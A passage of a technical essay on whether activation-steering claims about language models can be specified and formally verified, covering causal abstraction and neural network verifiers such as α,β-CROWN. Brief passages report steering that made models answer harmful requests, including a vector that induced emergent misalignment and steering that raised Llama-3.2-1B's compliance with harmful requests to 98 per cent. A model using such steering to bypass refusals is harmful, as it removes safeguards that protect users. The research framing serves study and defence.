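The effects on behaviour held up well on new questions. Across all the distinct settings, the average gain in probability was 0.124, compared with 0.125 on the questions used to choose the settings. At the 1-point budget, 23 of the 24 settings still changed the behaviour, but only 9 stayed within the budget. Raj notes that some of the failures to stay within budget may reflect wide confidence intervals rather than real damage.

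Steering that met the 3-point budget on three tests still lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 10 points on average. Raj used 64 of the problems, so the loss was statistically clear in only 14 of the 56 cases.

Multiple-choice results also didn't always hold for free-text answers, which a language model scored from 0 to 4 for how strongly they showed each behaviour.

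| Behaviour | Steered away from it | No steering | Steered towards it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Steering worked as intended in both directions only for sycophancy. Steering away from hallucination increased it, even with settings chosen by a careful procedure.

### Three kinds of error

A steering vector can have no effect, have the opposite effect, or change something the operator wanted to leave alone. Unwanted changes can extend far beyond the task that produced the vector. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B to write insecure code. They averaged the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations on the same programming requests, then added this vector to the original model.

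The original model almost never gave harmful answers on two safety benchmarks. With the vector, it gave them in all 16 categories of request, including financial advice and political campaigning. Harmful answers became more common as the vector's strength increased, then less common as the text became incoherent, so testing only at high strength could underestimate the problem. The vector came from deliberately unsafe training, so the experiment does not show that ordinary steering vectors have this effect.

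| Error | Measured example | How an average can hide it |
|---|---|---|
| No effect where one was wanted | Some behaviours barely moved on the typical input (Tan and colleagues) | Large effects on other inputs make up for it |
| The reverse effect | Almost half of the inputs in several datasets (Tan and colleagues) | Gains on other inputs outweigh it |
| An effect where none was wanted | A 10-point fall in mathematics accuracy (Raj) | The average covers only what researchers measure |

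An unwanted effect refutes a claim about a vector only if the specification also lists what must stay the same. If the specification for the month vector covered only the next token, a vector that produces "May" and then ruins the rest of the sentence would satisfy it.

### States that no prompt produces

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, April 2026) proves that steering almost surely puts a model into states that no prompt can produce. A proof that the model behaves well in every state a prompt can produce would therefore almost surely not cover steered runs.

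A model accepts prompts up to a maximum length, so the number of possible prompts is finite. Each prompt produces one state at a given layer and position, so the reachable states are isolated points in a continuous space. A prompt could produce a steered state only if adding the steering vector to one of these points gave exactly another.

This would be easy to rule out for a random vector, but researchers compute steering vectors from the model itself. Let Θ be the model's weights, F(s; Θ) the state produced by prompt s, and v(Θ) the steering vector. In simplified form, the proof uses the squared distance between a steered state and the natural state of another prompt, s′:

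g(Θ) = ‖F(s′; Θ) − F(s; Θ) − v(Θ)‖²

The two states coincide exactly when g(Θ) = 0. If the network uses smooth functions such as GELU, g is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. Mishra and colleagues construct one set of weights for which g is not zero, so randomly chosen weights make the states coincide with probability zero. They use earlier work by Nikolaou and colleagues to extend this result from random initial weights to models trained for a finite number of steps.

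The theorem requires at least two prompts on each side of the average. With only one on each side it would fail, because adding the difference between the two states to the second gives exactly the first. Mishra and colleagues also prove that if a vector is designed to make the steered state match a natural one at one token, the steered and natural runs almost surely diverge at the next.

The experiment used three models with about a billion parameters or fewer. At each position, an algorithm tried every token in the vocabulary to find the one that reproduced a given state. It recovered the original prompts from natural states, but with steered states it failed at the first token every time. The closest match was usually the original token, but the state it produced was still far from the steered one.

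The theorem concerns internal states, so prompts could still produce the same behaviour as steering. Llama-3.2-1B complied with 98 per cent of harmful requests when steered, 96 per cent when its reply was forced to begin with "Here", and 16 per cent with neither.

A proof that covers only reachable states therefore does not cover steering. Transplanting a whole state has a similar problem. The copied state is reachable, but Nikolaou and colleagues' result implies that only the prompt it came from produces it. So almost surely no single prompt produces both the copied state and the recipient's activations at earlier tokens.

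A verifier could avoid this difficulty by using an over-approximation, such as a set of intervals, that contains the steered states as well as the reachable ones. Its size would depend on how far steering moves the model's state. The theorem doesn't specify that distance, but the function vectors that Shih and colleagues tested were many times larger than the natural change. The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic, whereas rounding on a real computer could make two different states identical. However, a test on a model with weights rounded to 4 bits gave similar results.

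### Different vectors with the same measured effect

A proof about one steering vector would be more useful if it also covered others that behave the same way. The argument in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that many such vectors exist relies on an approximation. For a small strength α, the model's output scores change approximately in proportion to the vector:

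o(x, v) ≈ o(x, 0) + αJ(x)v

The matrix of first derivatives, J(x), describes how sensitive each output score is to each activation on prompt x. If J(x)v₀ = 0 for some vector v₀, then v and v + v₀ have the same first-order effect on the output scores.

The argument holds only if a single v₀ works for every prompt, but the proof treats J(x) as fixed even though it changes with x. J must also have insensitive directions. The evidence for these is indirect, because it comes from how little the activations vary in most directions rather than from J itself.

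The experiments covered five traits, such as politeness and formality, in two models. Adding a random vector at right angles to the steering vector made little difference to the average trait scores, but it did change the model's scores for the next token. In Qwen2.5-3B, steering towards formality moved the next-token scores by a distance of 43.7, and adding a perpendicular vector of the same size moved them by another 40.9, though the text remained about as formal.

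This difference matters for a task with exact answers. Two month vectors could have the same average accuracy and fail on different months, so a proof about one would not carry over to the other. To cover both, a verifier would have to include the whole range of vectors in the specification and bound their effect on the output for every prompt.

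## What would a sound statement about a task representation have to say?

The C standard defines the errors that Astrée looks for, but no standard defines what a function vector should do. Nobody could prove or refute the claim "this vector adds three months" without first specifying which model, prompts and outputs it covers.

### The edit, the inputs and the contexts

The claim is about one model, M, and one edit, e. M includes the number format and the software that runs the model. The edit inserts a particular vector at a particular layer and token positions, with a particular strength.

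The author of the claim then chooses:

- X, the set of inputs, such as the twelve months
- C, the set of contexts, where a context is everything in the prompt except the input
- f, the task, which assigns a right answer f(x) to each input x

The efficacy claim is:

for every c in C and every x in X, M_e(c, x) = f(x)

Here M_e(c, x) is the edited model's output when the prompt contains input x in context c. The same edit, at the same strength, has to work for every prompt. Adjusting the strength for each prompt would test a weaker claim and would still require a rule for choosing the strength on new prompts.

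The statement must also define "output". If it means the most probable next token, "May" counts as correct even if the model goes on to write "May I ask why?" A claim about the whole answer avoids this problem, but f(x) must then be a set of acceptable answers, since "May", "may" and "It's May" are all correct.

### What must stay the same

A vector could satisfy the efficacy claim and still make the model name months in reply to every other question. A second claim therefore limits how much other behaviour changes. Let Q be a set of prompts on which the vector should have no effect. Write P(q) for the probabilities that the unedited model gives to its possible outputs on prompt q, and P_e(q) for the probabilities with the edit. The claim is:

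for every q in Q, d(P_e(q), P(q)) ≤ δ

One suitable distance d is the largest amount by which the probability of any set of outputs differs between the two runs. If δ is 0.01, the probability of any kind of output, such as a refusal or a sentence in French, differs by at most one percentage point on every prompt in Q.

The month prompts cannot belong to Q, because the vector is supposed to change their answers. But a researcher can check what the model writes after the answer. In one run, the edited model answers "May" and continues. In the other, the researcher adds "May" to the prompt and the unedited model continues. If the vector changed only the answer, the probabilities of what follows should be nearly the same in both runs. They may differ, because the key-value cache in the edited run still contains keys and values that the model computed from the edited state.

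A specification needs both claims, because a vector of zeros satisfies the second perfectly but is useless. Ma and colleagues tested something close to the second claim. They listed in advance the unrelated information that a transplant should leave intact, then calculated the share that survived. That share is an average over the transplants they tried, whereas the bound δ has to hold on every prompt in Q.

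### Using one claim after another

Together, the two claims have the form of a procedure summary. The precondition is that the software runs M with edit e on a prompt made from some c in C and some x in X. The postcondition is that the answer is f(x) and that other behaviour changes by at most δ.

Suppose another claim covers an edit e′ for a task g, with inputs X′ and contexts C′. A researcher can chain the two claims, and conclude that the final answer is g(f(x)), if:

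f(x) is in X′ for every x in X, and the context of the second step is always in C′

Applying a vector for translating into French and then a vector for English antonyms fails this condition, because the first turns "hot" into "chaud", which is not one of the English words that the antonym claim covers. Month vectors meet the condition on inputs because every correct answer is a month.

The condition on contexts is easy to meet if each step is a separate run. The software takes only "May" from the first run, puts it into a fresh copy of the prompt and applies the next vector.

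Within a single run, the second edit acts on activations that the first has already changed. Mishra and colleagues' theorem suggests that almost surely no prompt produces such activations, so a claim about the second edit that covers only ordinary prompts would not apply. C′ would have to be a set of internal states large enough to include whatever the first edit leaves behind. Likewise, the two limits on side effects give a combined limit of δ + δ′ only if the second holds for a model that already contains the first edit.

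Success rates fall as steps are chained together. If each of two steps is right 90 per cent of the time, both are right at least 80 per cent of the time, provided that the second rate was measured on inputs that the first step produced. After ten such steps, the guaranteed minimum is zero. To measure how well an edit lasts within a run, Shih and colleagues followed their edited states through later moves of the D8 puzzle, in records that the model wrote itself. At each of the next three moves, the model's state agreed with the edit about 86 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that the edit persists, but it is not enough for a precondition, which has to hold every time.

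### From 144 runs to 10^94 prompts

For the month task, a researcher can fix one prompt and use a separate vector for each shift from 0 to 11. With twelve months and twelve shifts, the researcher can run all 144 cases and compare the answers with a table. If all 144 are right, the runs prove the efficacy claim for that prompt. The vectors in the earlier month experiment would almost certainly fail this test.

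The same runs are enough if the software picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, because each run gives the probability of every possible next token. The claim can then require the right month to have a probability of at least 0.99.

A successful test of the 144 cases would also prove that any sequence of these shifts, however long, ends on the right month if each shift is computed in a separate run. This follows because every answer is a valid input for the next step.

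The proof applies to only one implementation, because rounding differences on another graphics processor, or on the same one when it processes several prompts at once, can change which of two tokens with nearly equal scores scores higher. Recording the difference between the top two scores in each run would show which answers are at risk of changing.

Suppose the prompt also contains free text, which can be any sequence of tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. The table shows how long it would take to test every prompt at 10,000 runs per second.

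| Free tokens | Possible texts | Runs, for 144 cases each | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 144 | Less than a second |
| 1 | 50,000 | 7.2 million | 12 minutes |
| 2 | 2.5 billion | 360 billion | More than a year |
| 3 | 1.25 × 10^14 | 1.8 × 10^16 | About 57,000 years |
| 20 | About 10^94 | About 10^96 | More than 10^84 years |

The claim may also be false for some of these prompts. Most of the 10^94 texts are gibberish, but some are instructions, such as "Answer in French" or "Give the previous month instead". Either the model follows the instruction and does not output "May", or the vector overrides the instruction. Whoever makes the claim has to decide which behaviour is correct, and then either exclude these texts from C or let the correct answer depend on the context. There is no exact test for whether twenty tokens amount to an instruction.

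Building the contexts from a template is more practical. Sentences that combine 1,000 names, 500 places and 200 verbs give 100 million contexts. With 144 cases each, testing them all would take about 17 days. For much larger sets, a single calculation has to cover many prompts at once, as neural network verifiers attempt to do.

### Tasks without an agreed answer

The instruction "be honest" has no function f that gives the correct answer to every question. Some questions have an obvious honest answer, but for others the answer depends on what the model represents as true, if anything, and on how much it should volunteer. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) point out in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that researchers often have only a vague, partial description of a task that extends far beyond the cases they have listed.

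Researchers can replace f with something they can compute, such as how strongly the model prefers one of two prepared answers. "The vector makes the honest answer more likely on each of these 50 questions" is a precise claim that they can settle with 100 runs, 50 with the vector and 50 without. But a vector could pass this test by favouring one answer label, as Tan and colleagues found some vectors do. Even if it passed without that bias, the result would cover only those 50 questions.

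Researchers often use another language model to judge free-text answers. A proof would then show only that the judge labels every answer as honest, and some of those answers could still be dishonest if the judge is wrong.

A specification can also cover just one part of a vague task such as honesty. For example, it could require that the model never answer "yes" to any of a fixed list of questions asking whether it is human. A verifier could check this requirement, although it is far from a definition of honesty.

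### Causal abstraction

The efficacy claim is about outputs, so a model could satisfy it by any method. Some researchers want to show more, for example that the model stores a shift and adds it to the month. For that they need a definition of what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm, and the usual one comes from the theory of causal abstraction.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the idea with a network that adds three digits, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that the network first computes x + y, stores the sum in a particular group of activations and then adds z. To test this, a researcher runs the network on (1, 2, 3) but replaces that group of activations with the ones from a run on (4, 5, 6). If the hypothesis is right, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. Replacing part of one run's state with the same part from another run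 is called an interchange intervention.

The definition requires the network and the algorithm to agree for every pair of inputs. The same has to hold for the activations that store z. Three digits give 1,000 inputs, or a million pairs, so a researcher could test every pair on a small network.

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, give more general definitions. Let N be the network and A the algorithm. A function τ translates the network's states into values of the algorithm's variables, and a function ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The central condition is:

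τ(N after intervention i) = A after intervention ω(i), for every permitted i

A researcher can intervene on the network and translate the result into the algorithm's terms, or translate the intervention and perform it on the algorithm. Both methods have to give the same values.

This condition is weak if it permits few interventions. Beckers and Halpern show that under an earlier definition, two unrelated models can each count as an abstraction of the other if only one input occurs and nobody intervenes. They tighten the definition in stages, and the strictest version, constructive abstraction, requires each variable of the algorithm to have its own group of network variables, with no overlap between groups. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that without such a requirement, agreement under intervention does not show where the network represents each variable.

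Beckers and Halpern also prove that, under one of their intermediate definitions, if one model abstracts a second and the second abstracts a third, then the first abstracts the third. This composition rule combines descriptions of a single computation at different levels of detail. Showing that a model can perform one task after another still requires the chaining condition above.

Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own group of neurons. Distributed alignment search, introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), therefore learns an invertible map from the activations to new coordinates. Each variable has its own set of these coordinates, and the rest represent everything irrelevant to the variables. The researcher replaces one variable's coordinates with those from another run, then maps the result back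 to ordinary activations.

The method found perfect matches in small experiments on two relations, equality and lexical entailment (whether one word's meaning implies another's). But the representation of entailment turned out to consist of separate representations of the individual words, so the perfect match had not shown that the network stored the relation as a single unit.

For the month task, the algorithm could have a variable K for the shift and output the month K places after the query. Suppose a prompt demonstrates a shift of five and ends on February, so the model outputs "July". Replacing K with its value from a run that demonstrates a shift of three should change the answer to "May". One prompt for each of the 144 combinations of month and shift gives 20,736 ordered pairs of runs, so a researcher could test all of them here too.

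The result would not cover function vectors, because an interchange intervention uses values from one actual run and a function vector is an average over many. The broader theory in *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) allows many more kinds of change to a network's computation, including activation steering.

### Matching results and covering every case

Researchers usually test only a sample of interventions and report the interchange intervention accuracy, which *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) defines as the proportion of interchange interventions for which the network and the algorithm give the same output. The score is rarely perfect for a language model, and researchers generally accept an approximate match. Even a perfect score on a sample does not establish exact abstraction, which, according to *Everything,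 Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), requires all possible interventions to have the same effect in the network and the algorithm.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) treats such a score as an average over a stated distribution of inputs and a stated distribution of interventions. Changing either distribution changes the claim. For example, a test that swaps each variable with probability 0.1 mostly makes small changes, while one that uses 0.5 makes much larger ones, so a high score on the first does not establish a high score on the second.

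By the simplest of Asiaee's bounds, estimating a score to within one percentage point with 95 per cent confidence takes about 18,400 tests.

Abstract interpretation also relates a detailed system to a simpler one, but its condition is different:

| Theory | Condition | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract interpretation | α(f(S)) ⊑ f#(α(S)) | Every set of states S |
| Causal abstraction | τ(N after i) = A after ω(i) | Every permitted intervention i, though researchers usually test a sample |

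The first condition is the soundness rule for program analysers, which allows an answer that is too broad. Causal abstraction requires equality, which is closer to completeness in the abstract interpretation sense than to soundness.

This affects whether an inexact result can be used in a proof. Astrée could rule out an overflow even with loose bounds, because the true values still lay inside them. If an algorithm matches a network on 95 per cent of interventions, its predictions for the other 5 per cent can be wrong in any way, so the algorithm cannot replace the network in a proof.

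An algorithm that predicted sets of outputs could avoid this problem. It might predict "April, May or June" and count as sound if the network's output always fell within the predicted set. It would be less informative than an exact match but more useful for a proof than an algorithm that is usually right.

### When every network matches every algorithm

Another objection is that an exact match may reveal little about the network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if researchers may use any invertible map, however complicated, then any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that performs the task. They assume that the inputs are countable and that different inputs produce different states at every layer. They also assume that, at every layer, each possible output has some state that leads to it, and that the network has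 room for the algorithm's variables in the right order. They consider these assumptions reasonable.

Roughly, the map can act as a lookup table. Each state identifies the input that produced it, so a sufficiently complicated map can recover the input and compute the value the algorithm's variable should have. After a swap, the map can produce a state that makes the network give the output the algorithm predicts, in which case the map performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

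Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps, using invertible neural networks. One task was to finish a sentence in which two people find something and one of them gives it to the other. The maps reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 per cent for Pythia language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. Linear maps came close to this accuracy only when the model was fully trained.

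The same paper partly answers the objection. The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that researchers can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. The learned map scored poorly when the test sentences used names absent from the training sentences. A map that works only for names in its training sentences is weak evidence about how the model handles names in general.

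Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and keep the permissive definition. They think a network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense if a researcher can use the map to control the network exactly as the algorithm predicts, but they don't think every such match is a good explanation. A good explanation should help predict what the network will do in new cases, and this is more likely if the map uses representations that the network uses.

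Their example is a child who can tell whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, where the objects in each pair are either "same" or "different". If the child has learned the general algorithm and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, they should succeed with arrows as well as shapes and faces.

Another response is to allow only linear maps, as most researchers already do. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that this is not enough. They trained a linear map to find a feature that a competent model should not have, which makes the verb plural when the subject is a woman. Copying this supposed feature between sentences in Pythia-1B changed which verb form the model favoured. The map had combined a direction that separates male from female subjects with another that controls whether the verb is singular or plural, although grammar does not connect the two.

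A more plausible hypothesis had the same problem. The researchers found a feature in Llama 3.1 8B that seemed to record whether to carry a one when adding two-digit numbers. Changing it in the sum 27 + 64 could turn the answer from 91 into 81. But when they deleted the two dimensions that contained the feature, the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. The model could evidently add without it, though models can sometimes compensate for a deleted part. The paper concludes that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful account of the network.

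Simplicity is another possible test. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, include it among the qualities that make an explanation more likely to be true, and they measure it partly by the length of the explanation's description. A lookup table would do badly on this measure. But simplicity is only a reason to prefer one explanation to another. The idea that the month vectors moved the month by the demonstrated shift was simple, but it was wrong for some of the vectors.

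These objections do not affect the efficacy claim, which refers only to outputs and involves no map. They matter when a researcher tests some prompts, concludes that the model follows an algorithm, and uses that algorithm to predict the model's outputs on the rest. A proof that used the algorithm to avoid analysing the whole network would first have to show that the algorithm and the network agree on every case the proof covers.

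### Unsound and incomplete results

Once a claim is precise, we can compare errors in steering with errors in program analysis. The comparison is imperfect because an analyser checks a program without changing it, whereas a steering method produces a vector that changes the model. If the steered model gives the wrong month, it has a fault whether or not anyone claimed that it worked. The failure resembles unsoundness only if someone has treated the vector's test results as proof that it always works.

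An analyser also raises an alarm when it cannot prove a division safe, so an engineer can investigate before the program runs. A vector gives no such warning, and once the software inserts it, it acts on every prompt, including any where it does harm.

| | Program analyser | Network verifier | Steering method |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it produces | A verdict on a program | A verdict on a network and a specification | A vector, which researchers then test |
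| Unsound result | It reports no errors, but some run contains one | It reports that the specification holds, but some permitted input violates it | The vector passes its tests, but for some c and x the answer is wrong, or other behaviour changes by more than δ |
| Incomplete result | It raises a false alarm about correct code | It returns "unknown", or reports a violation that no permitted input causes | The method misses a vector that would work, or the tests reject one that does |
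| Where the analogy with program analysis fails | Not applicable | A fixed network always finishes on a bounded input, so a verifier can be both sound and complete, given enough time | A wrong answer is a fault in the steered model and not just in a verdict about it, and the vector cannot return "unknown" |

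## Can neural network verifiers prove such a statement?

When a claim covers too many prompts to run, a neural network verifier tries to check them all in one calculation. The user supplies a network, a set of inputs and a description of unacceptable outputs, and the verifier tries to prove that no input in the set produces such an output.

To put a transplant into this form, we can cut the model at the layer where the researcher adds the vector v. The layers after the cut become the network to verify, and its inputs are the internal states h that the earlier layers pass on. If the right answer is "May", the output to check is the margin, which here means the score of "May" minus the highest score of any other token. The claim is:

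for every h in H, margin(h + v) > 0

The user chooses a separate set of states H for each month. Adding a fixed vector only shifts H, and a verifier can compute that shift exactly. The difficulty comes from the layers that follow.

### A transplant small enough to check by hand

Suppose a state consists of two numbers, h1 and h2, each between −1 and 1, and the transplant adds the vector (2, 0). In the new state s, s1 is between 1 and 3 and s2 is between −1 and 1. Suppose also that the rest of the network computes:

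margin = ReLU(s1 + s2) + ReLU(s1 − s2) − 1

ReLU is a function that many networks apply at each neuron. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0.

The margin is always positive. Since s1 is at least 1 and s2 is between −1 and 1, neither ReLU receives a negative input, so the margin simplifies to 2s1 − 1, which lies between 1 and 5. The vector is necessary, because without it the state (0, 0) gives a margin of −1.

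A verifier has to prove this without anyone simplifying the expression first. Interval analysis bounds both s1 + s2 and s1 − s2 between 0 and 4, so it bounds the margin between −1 and 7. That range includes negative values, so the statement isn't proved. But a margin of −1 would require s2 to be −1 in one term and 1 in the other. As with x − x, interval analysis doesn't track that both terms use the same number.

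Zonotopes keep this connection. Researchers at ETH Zurich brought them to network verification in 2018 with a tool called AI2. As *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* (2021) defines it, a zonotope is a centre plus a weighted sum of error terms, each of which can take any value from −1 to 1. Different neurons can share an error term. Here s1 = 2 + e1 and s2 = e2, so:

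s1 + s2 = 2 + e1 + e2

s1 − s2 = 2 + e1 − e2

Neither can be negative, so the ReLUs change nothing. When the verifier adds the two expressions, e2 cancels, and the margin is 3 + 2e1. This gives the exact range, from 1 to 5.

Linear bound propagation, the method behind CROWN (2018) and DeepPoly (2019), finds two linear functions for each neuron, one that never exceeds the neuron's value and one that never falls below it. It then substitutes these functions into the margin, working back from the output layer by layer until only the inputs remain. In this example each ReLU equals its input, so the margin becomes (s1 + s2) + (s1 − s2) − 1 = 2s1 − 1, which is at least 1.

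### When a ReLU can go either way

Now let h2 range from −2 to 2. The true range of the margin is still 1 to 5, but the input z of each ReLU can now be anything from −1 to 5. Verifiers call such a ReLU unstable, because some states switch it on and others switch it off. No single straight line follows its graph, so the verifier encloses it between two:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ (5/6)(z + 1), for any α from 0 to 1

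The upper line joins the two ends of the graph. The lower line is valid for every slope α in the range, but the choice determines whether the proof succeeds. With the same slope for both ReLUs:

margin ≥ α(s1 + s2) + α(s1 − s2) − 1 = 2αs1 − 1 ≥ 2α − 1

| Slope of the lower line | Lower bound on the margin | Does it prove the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 for both | −1 | No |
| 1 for one ReLU, 0 for the other | −2 | No |
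| 1/2 for both | 0 | No, because the margin must be above 0 |
| 5/6 for both, parallel to the upper line | 2/3 | Yes |
| 1 for both | 1 | Yes, and the bound is exact |

A version of CROWN called α-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent, the same kind of step-by-step improvement used to train networks. Every slope it tries gives a sound bound, so it can stop at any time and keep the best bound found.

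The verifier cannot prove some true claims, whatever the slope. Suppose the specification is that the margin never exceeds 5.5. The true maximum is 5, but when s1 = 3 and s2 = 0, both ReLUs receive 3 and the upper line allows each to output 10/3. The bound on the margin is then 17/3, or about 5.67. The upper line cannot be tightened, because it is already the edge of the smallest convex region that contains the ReLU's graph. Any verifier that encloses each ReLU separately in a convex region has this problem. Salman and colleagues, cited in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026), call it the convex relaxation barrier.

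Branch and bound gets past the barrier by considering cases:

- If both ReLUs receive numbers of at least 0, the margin is 2s1 − 1, which is at most 5.
- If s1 + s2 is negative, that ReLU outputs 0. Since s2 is at least −2, s1 must be below 2, and the margin, s1 − s2 − 1, is below 3.
- If s1 − s2 is negative, the same argument applies with the sign of s2 reversed.

The two inputs add up to 2s1, which is at least 2, so they cannot both be negative. The margin therefore never exceeds 5.

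The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, combines this method with adjustable slopes. The β refers to extra parameters that add the condition defining a case, such as "s1 + s2 is negative", to the calculation of that case's bounds. If the bound for one case is still too loose, the verifier splits that case again. Because a ReLU network has finitely many ReLUs, this process can settle every claim of this kind about it, given enough time and exact arithmetic.

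### The price of an exact answer

Twenty unstable ReLUs can produce about a million on-off patterns, and each additional one doubles that number. The network is linear for any one pattern, so a standard algorithm can check that pattern quickly. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) cites a 2017 result by Katz and colleagues that exact verification is NP-hard. For ReLU networks the problem is NP-complete, which means that a counterexample is easy to check, but every known algorithm can take exponential time to find one or rule one out.

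Verifying neural networks is hard because they can encode logic problems, as a test set in the annual verification competition, VNN-COMP, shows. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 networks that encode logical formulas with up to 100 true-or-false variables. Half of each network evaluates the formula, and the other half detects inputs that are not exactly 0 or 1. A counterexample to the specification is a set of values that makes the formula true, so a fast method for verifying every ReLU network would also solve every such logic problem.

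Four of the thirteen tools in the competition nevertheless solved all 100 cases. NP-completeness describes the worst case, so a particular network may be easier to verify. Program analysis faces a different obstacle, because Rice's theorem rules out a perfect analyser however much time it has.

How hard a network is to verify also depends on how it computes its function. Albarghouthi describes results showing that for any network, another network computes nearly the same function and can be handled by interval analysis with almost no loss of precision. But the construction is likely to produce an exponentially large network. Relusplitter makes networks harder to verify by rewriting them to compute the same function with more unstable ReLUs. On 120 problems that included such rewritten networks, α,β-CROWN solved all of them, PyRAT solved 94, and a simple baseline that used α-CROWN without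 branching solved 52.

Memory also limits verification. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) note that standard implementations keep all the weights and linear-bound coefficients on one GPU. They adapt methods used to train large models to divide this data among several GPUs.

### Starting inside the network

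In the toy example, H was given. For a real model, someone has to choose the set of states H and show that it contains the state produced by every prompt in the claim. The proof does not apply to prompts whose states lie outside H. If H also contains states that no prompt produces, one of them may have a negative margin, and the verifier will then report a violation that cannot occur.

A verifier is only useful when there are too many prompts to run, so we can't find out which states occur by running every prompt through the early layers. The alternative is to start with a set of inputs and carry it through those layers, which loosens the bounds before the proof reaches the vector. H must also describe the states at every token position, because later layers attend to earlier tokens. In GPT-2, which has 768 numbers per position, the state for a ten-token prompt has 7,680 numbers.

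The proof is easiest at the very end of the model. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* gives an exact formula for a transformer without the final normalisation step, in which each token's score is a linear function of the final state. Suppose the model's answer is y, and m(t) is the amount by which its score exceeds that of another token t. If each number in the final state can change by up to ε, the answer is certain to stay the same exactly when:

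m(t) > ε‖u(y) − u(t)‖₁ for every other token t

Here u(t) is the list of weights that turns the final state into the score of t, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a list's entries. The method in *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) can therefore decide this question with no over-approximation. But researchers insert function vectors much earlier, so a proof about a function vector would have to cover most of the model.

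The safeNLP benchmark shows what a proof that starts from internal representations can and cannot establish. It uses small classifiers with about 4,000 parameters. One detects when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine, and another deals with medical queries. Each specification starts from variants of a sentence, with typing errors, changed words and new phrasing. A language model called Sentence-BERT turns each variant into a vector. The specification requires the classifier to give the right label at every point in the smallest box around these vectors, in a 30-dimensional space.

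The two best tools settled all 1,080 of these problems, proving 418 and finding counterexamples to 662. A counterexample is a point in the box, but Sentence-BERT may not map any sentence to that point. A new paraphrase of the original sentence could also fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply. The proofs cover only the small classifier, not Sentence-BERT, which does most of the interpreting of the sentence.

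Function vectors have the same two problems. A verifier can cover the steered states by adding the vector to the whole box, but it cannot check whether the original box was large enough.

### The competition in 2026

Thirteen tools competed in VNN-COMP 2026, which had 24 main benchmarks with 3,373 problems. The organisers ran every tool themselves, on hardware of equal cost. The table lists the five tools that solved the most problems.

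| Tool | Properties proved | Properties refuted | Total solved | Wrong or unsupported answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 | 94 |
| Bright | 1,026 | 1,022 | 2,048 | 0 |

The last column includes refutations without a valid counterexample, so not all of these errors are false proofs. Agate, a tool outside the top five, had 955 such errors and received no credit for any refutation. Its developer reports a last-minute bug that made its counterexamples invalid.

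Vibecheck came second even though its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. It combines zonotopes, linear bounds and branch and bound, so an AI system can now implement the field's main methods and get close to the best available performance.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify:

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
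|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | About 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| Image classifiers for CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Image generators, each joined to a network that checks the image | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

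The generators are large, but only five input numbers can vary, so a verifier can divide the input space into small pieces. For VGG-16, the 18 specifications ranged from changes to a single pixel to changes across the whole image. A small enough change leaves most ReLUs stable, which makes the network close to linear.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the transformers, because the benchmark's designers removed the images that a basic version of CROWN could verify. But they also simplified the networks, using two or three layers with three attention heads each and replacing layer normalisation, a standard part of language models, with a simpler operation. The specification allows each colour value to change by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary digital image.

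Training can make networks easier to verify, but it lowers their accuracy. Another benchmark uses image classifiers trained this way. One of them, trained to withstand changes of 2/255, labelled 83.5 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could certify 66.0 per cent. For a similar network trained to withstand changes of 8/255, the figures were 57.2 and 35.5 per cent.

### Why attention is hard to bound

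An attention head multiplies queries by keys, and both come from the same residual stream. Suppose a query q can be anything from −1 to 1 and the key always equals it. Their product, q², is between 0 and 1, but interval analysis ignores that they are equal and gives a range of −1 to 1. Ordinary linear bounds also lose precision because a product of two varying numbers is not linear.

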